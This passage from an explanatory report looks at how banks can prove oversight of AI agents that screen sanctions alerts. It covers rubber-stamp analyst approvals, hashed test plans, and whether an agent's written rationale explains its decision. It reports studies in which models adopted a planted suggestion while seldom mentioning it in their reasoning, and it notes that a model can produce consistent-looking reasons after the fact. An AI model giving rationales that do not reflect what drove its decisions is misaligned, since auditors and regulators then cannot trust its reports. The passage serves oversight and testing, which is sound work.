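| Test results, including failures, and what the bank did about them | When the bank learned of a fault and how quickly it acted |

*Provable Compliance* (2026), a proposed standard for such evidence, adds an analysis of who owns and controls the parties to a payment. OFAC's restrictions also cover any company at least 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by sanctioned people, even if no list names it. If the agent checks only the company's name, the record will correctly show whether that name is on a list, but not whether sanctioned people own enough of the company for the restrictions to apply.

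A bank is likely to present its record of approvals as proof of human oversight. But if the record shows that an analyst approved 600 closures in a day, opened none of the documents and never disagreed with the agent, it proves that the analyst was not overseeing the agent. The bank should check for such patterns itself and give the analyst fewer files if it finds them.

An investigator may also suspect that the bank chose its pass mark after seeing the results. Before running the main test, Huyut wrote the hypotheses and the pass mark in a file and computed its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A bank could give the hash of its test plan to its internal auditors before each test. It should also keep the test cases. Huyut could find the faulty dates in the safety test only because the cases still existed.

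### How far can a written rationale count as evidence?

The agent's own explanation is the easiest record to misread, because it looks like an analyst's note but may not describe what produced the decision. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews experiments in which researchers slipped a suggested answer into a question. The models usually adopted the suggestion and wrote out reasons for it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. These models date from early 2025, and Barez and colleagues acknowledge a criticism that such tests can overstate the problem. They still argue that written reasoning is not a sufficient explanation without further checks.

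In the Volkonin case, the agent wrote that it closed the alert because the payee's address differed from the one on the list. The note doesn't prove that this was the reason, because the agent might have closed the alert even if the addresses had matched, since the payment resembled thousands of innocent ones. The note does prove what the agent wrote and when, and if it quotes the old address, it is also good evidence that the agent had read the invoice.

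A bank can make a rationale more useful by having software check it. The simplest check is whether the reasons fit the decision. In Huyut's test, this check would have caught 17 of the 24 misses by the model that contradicted itself. *Reasoning Consistency Scanning* (2026) points out that such checks need only the written record, but that a model can also produce consistent reasons after making the decision.

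A stronger check is to change the facts, for example by removing a suspicious link between two accounts, and see whether the system responds properly. Torres and colleagues did this, and their best system scored only 0.76 out of 1, although nearly all of its citations were valid. Its citations were therefore more trustworthy than its explanations of its decisions.

Requiring a longer explanation is less likely to help. *Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) required AI reviewers to copy a key figure into their answers so they couldn't overlook it. Across 288 cases, one model's fully correct answers fell from 23 to 17, while another's rose from 24 to 34.

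Human analysts also make up reasons for decisions they reached in other ways, and investigators accept their notes as evidence. Investigators can question the analyst, who may only think they remember the case. The bank can test an agent's rationale in a way it can't test a person's, by giving the agent the Volkonin file again with the address changed to match the sanctions list, and repeating this a hundred times. If the agent still closes the alert, the address was not the real reason. The bank has to do this while the model is still available, which is a good reason to test a sample of rationales every month instead of waiting for an investigator to ask.
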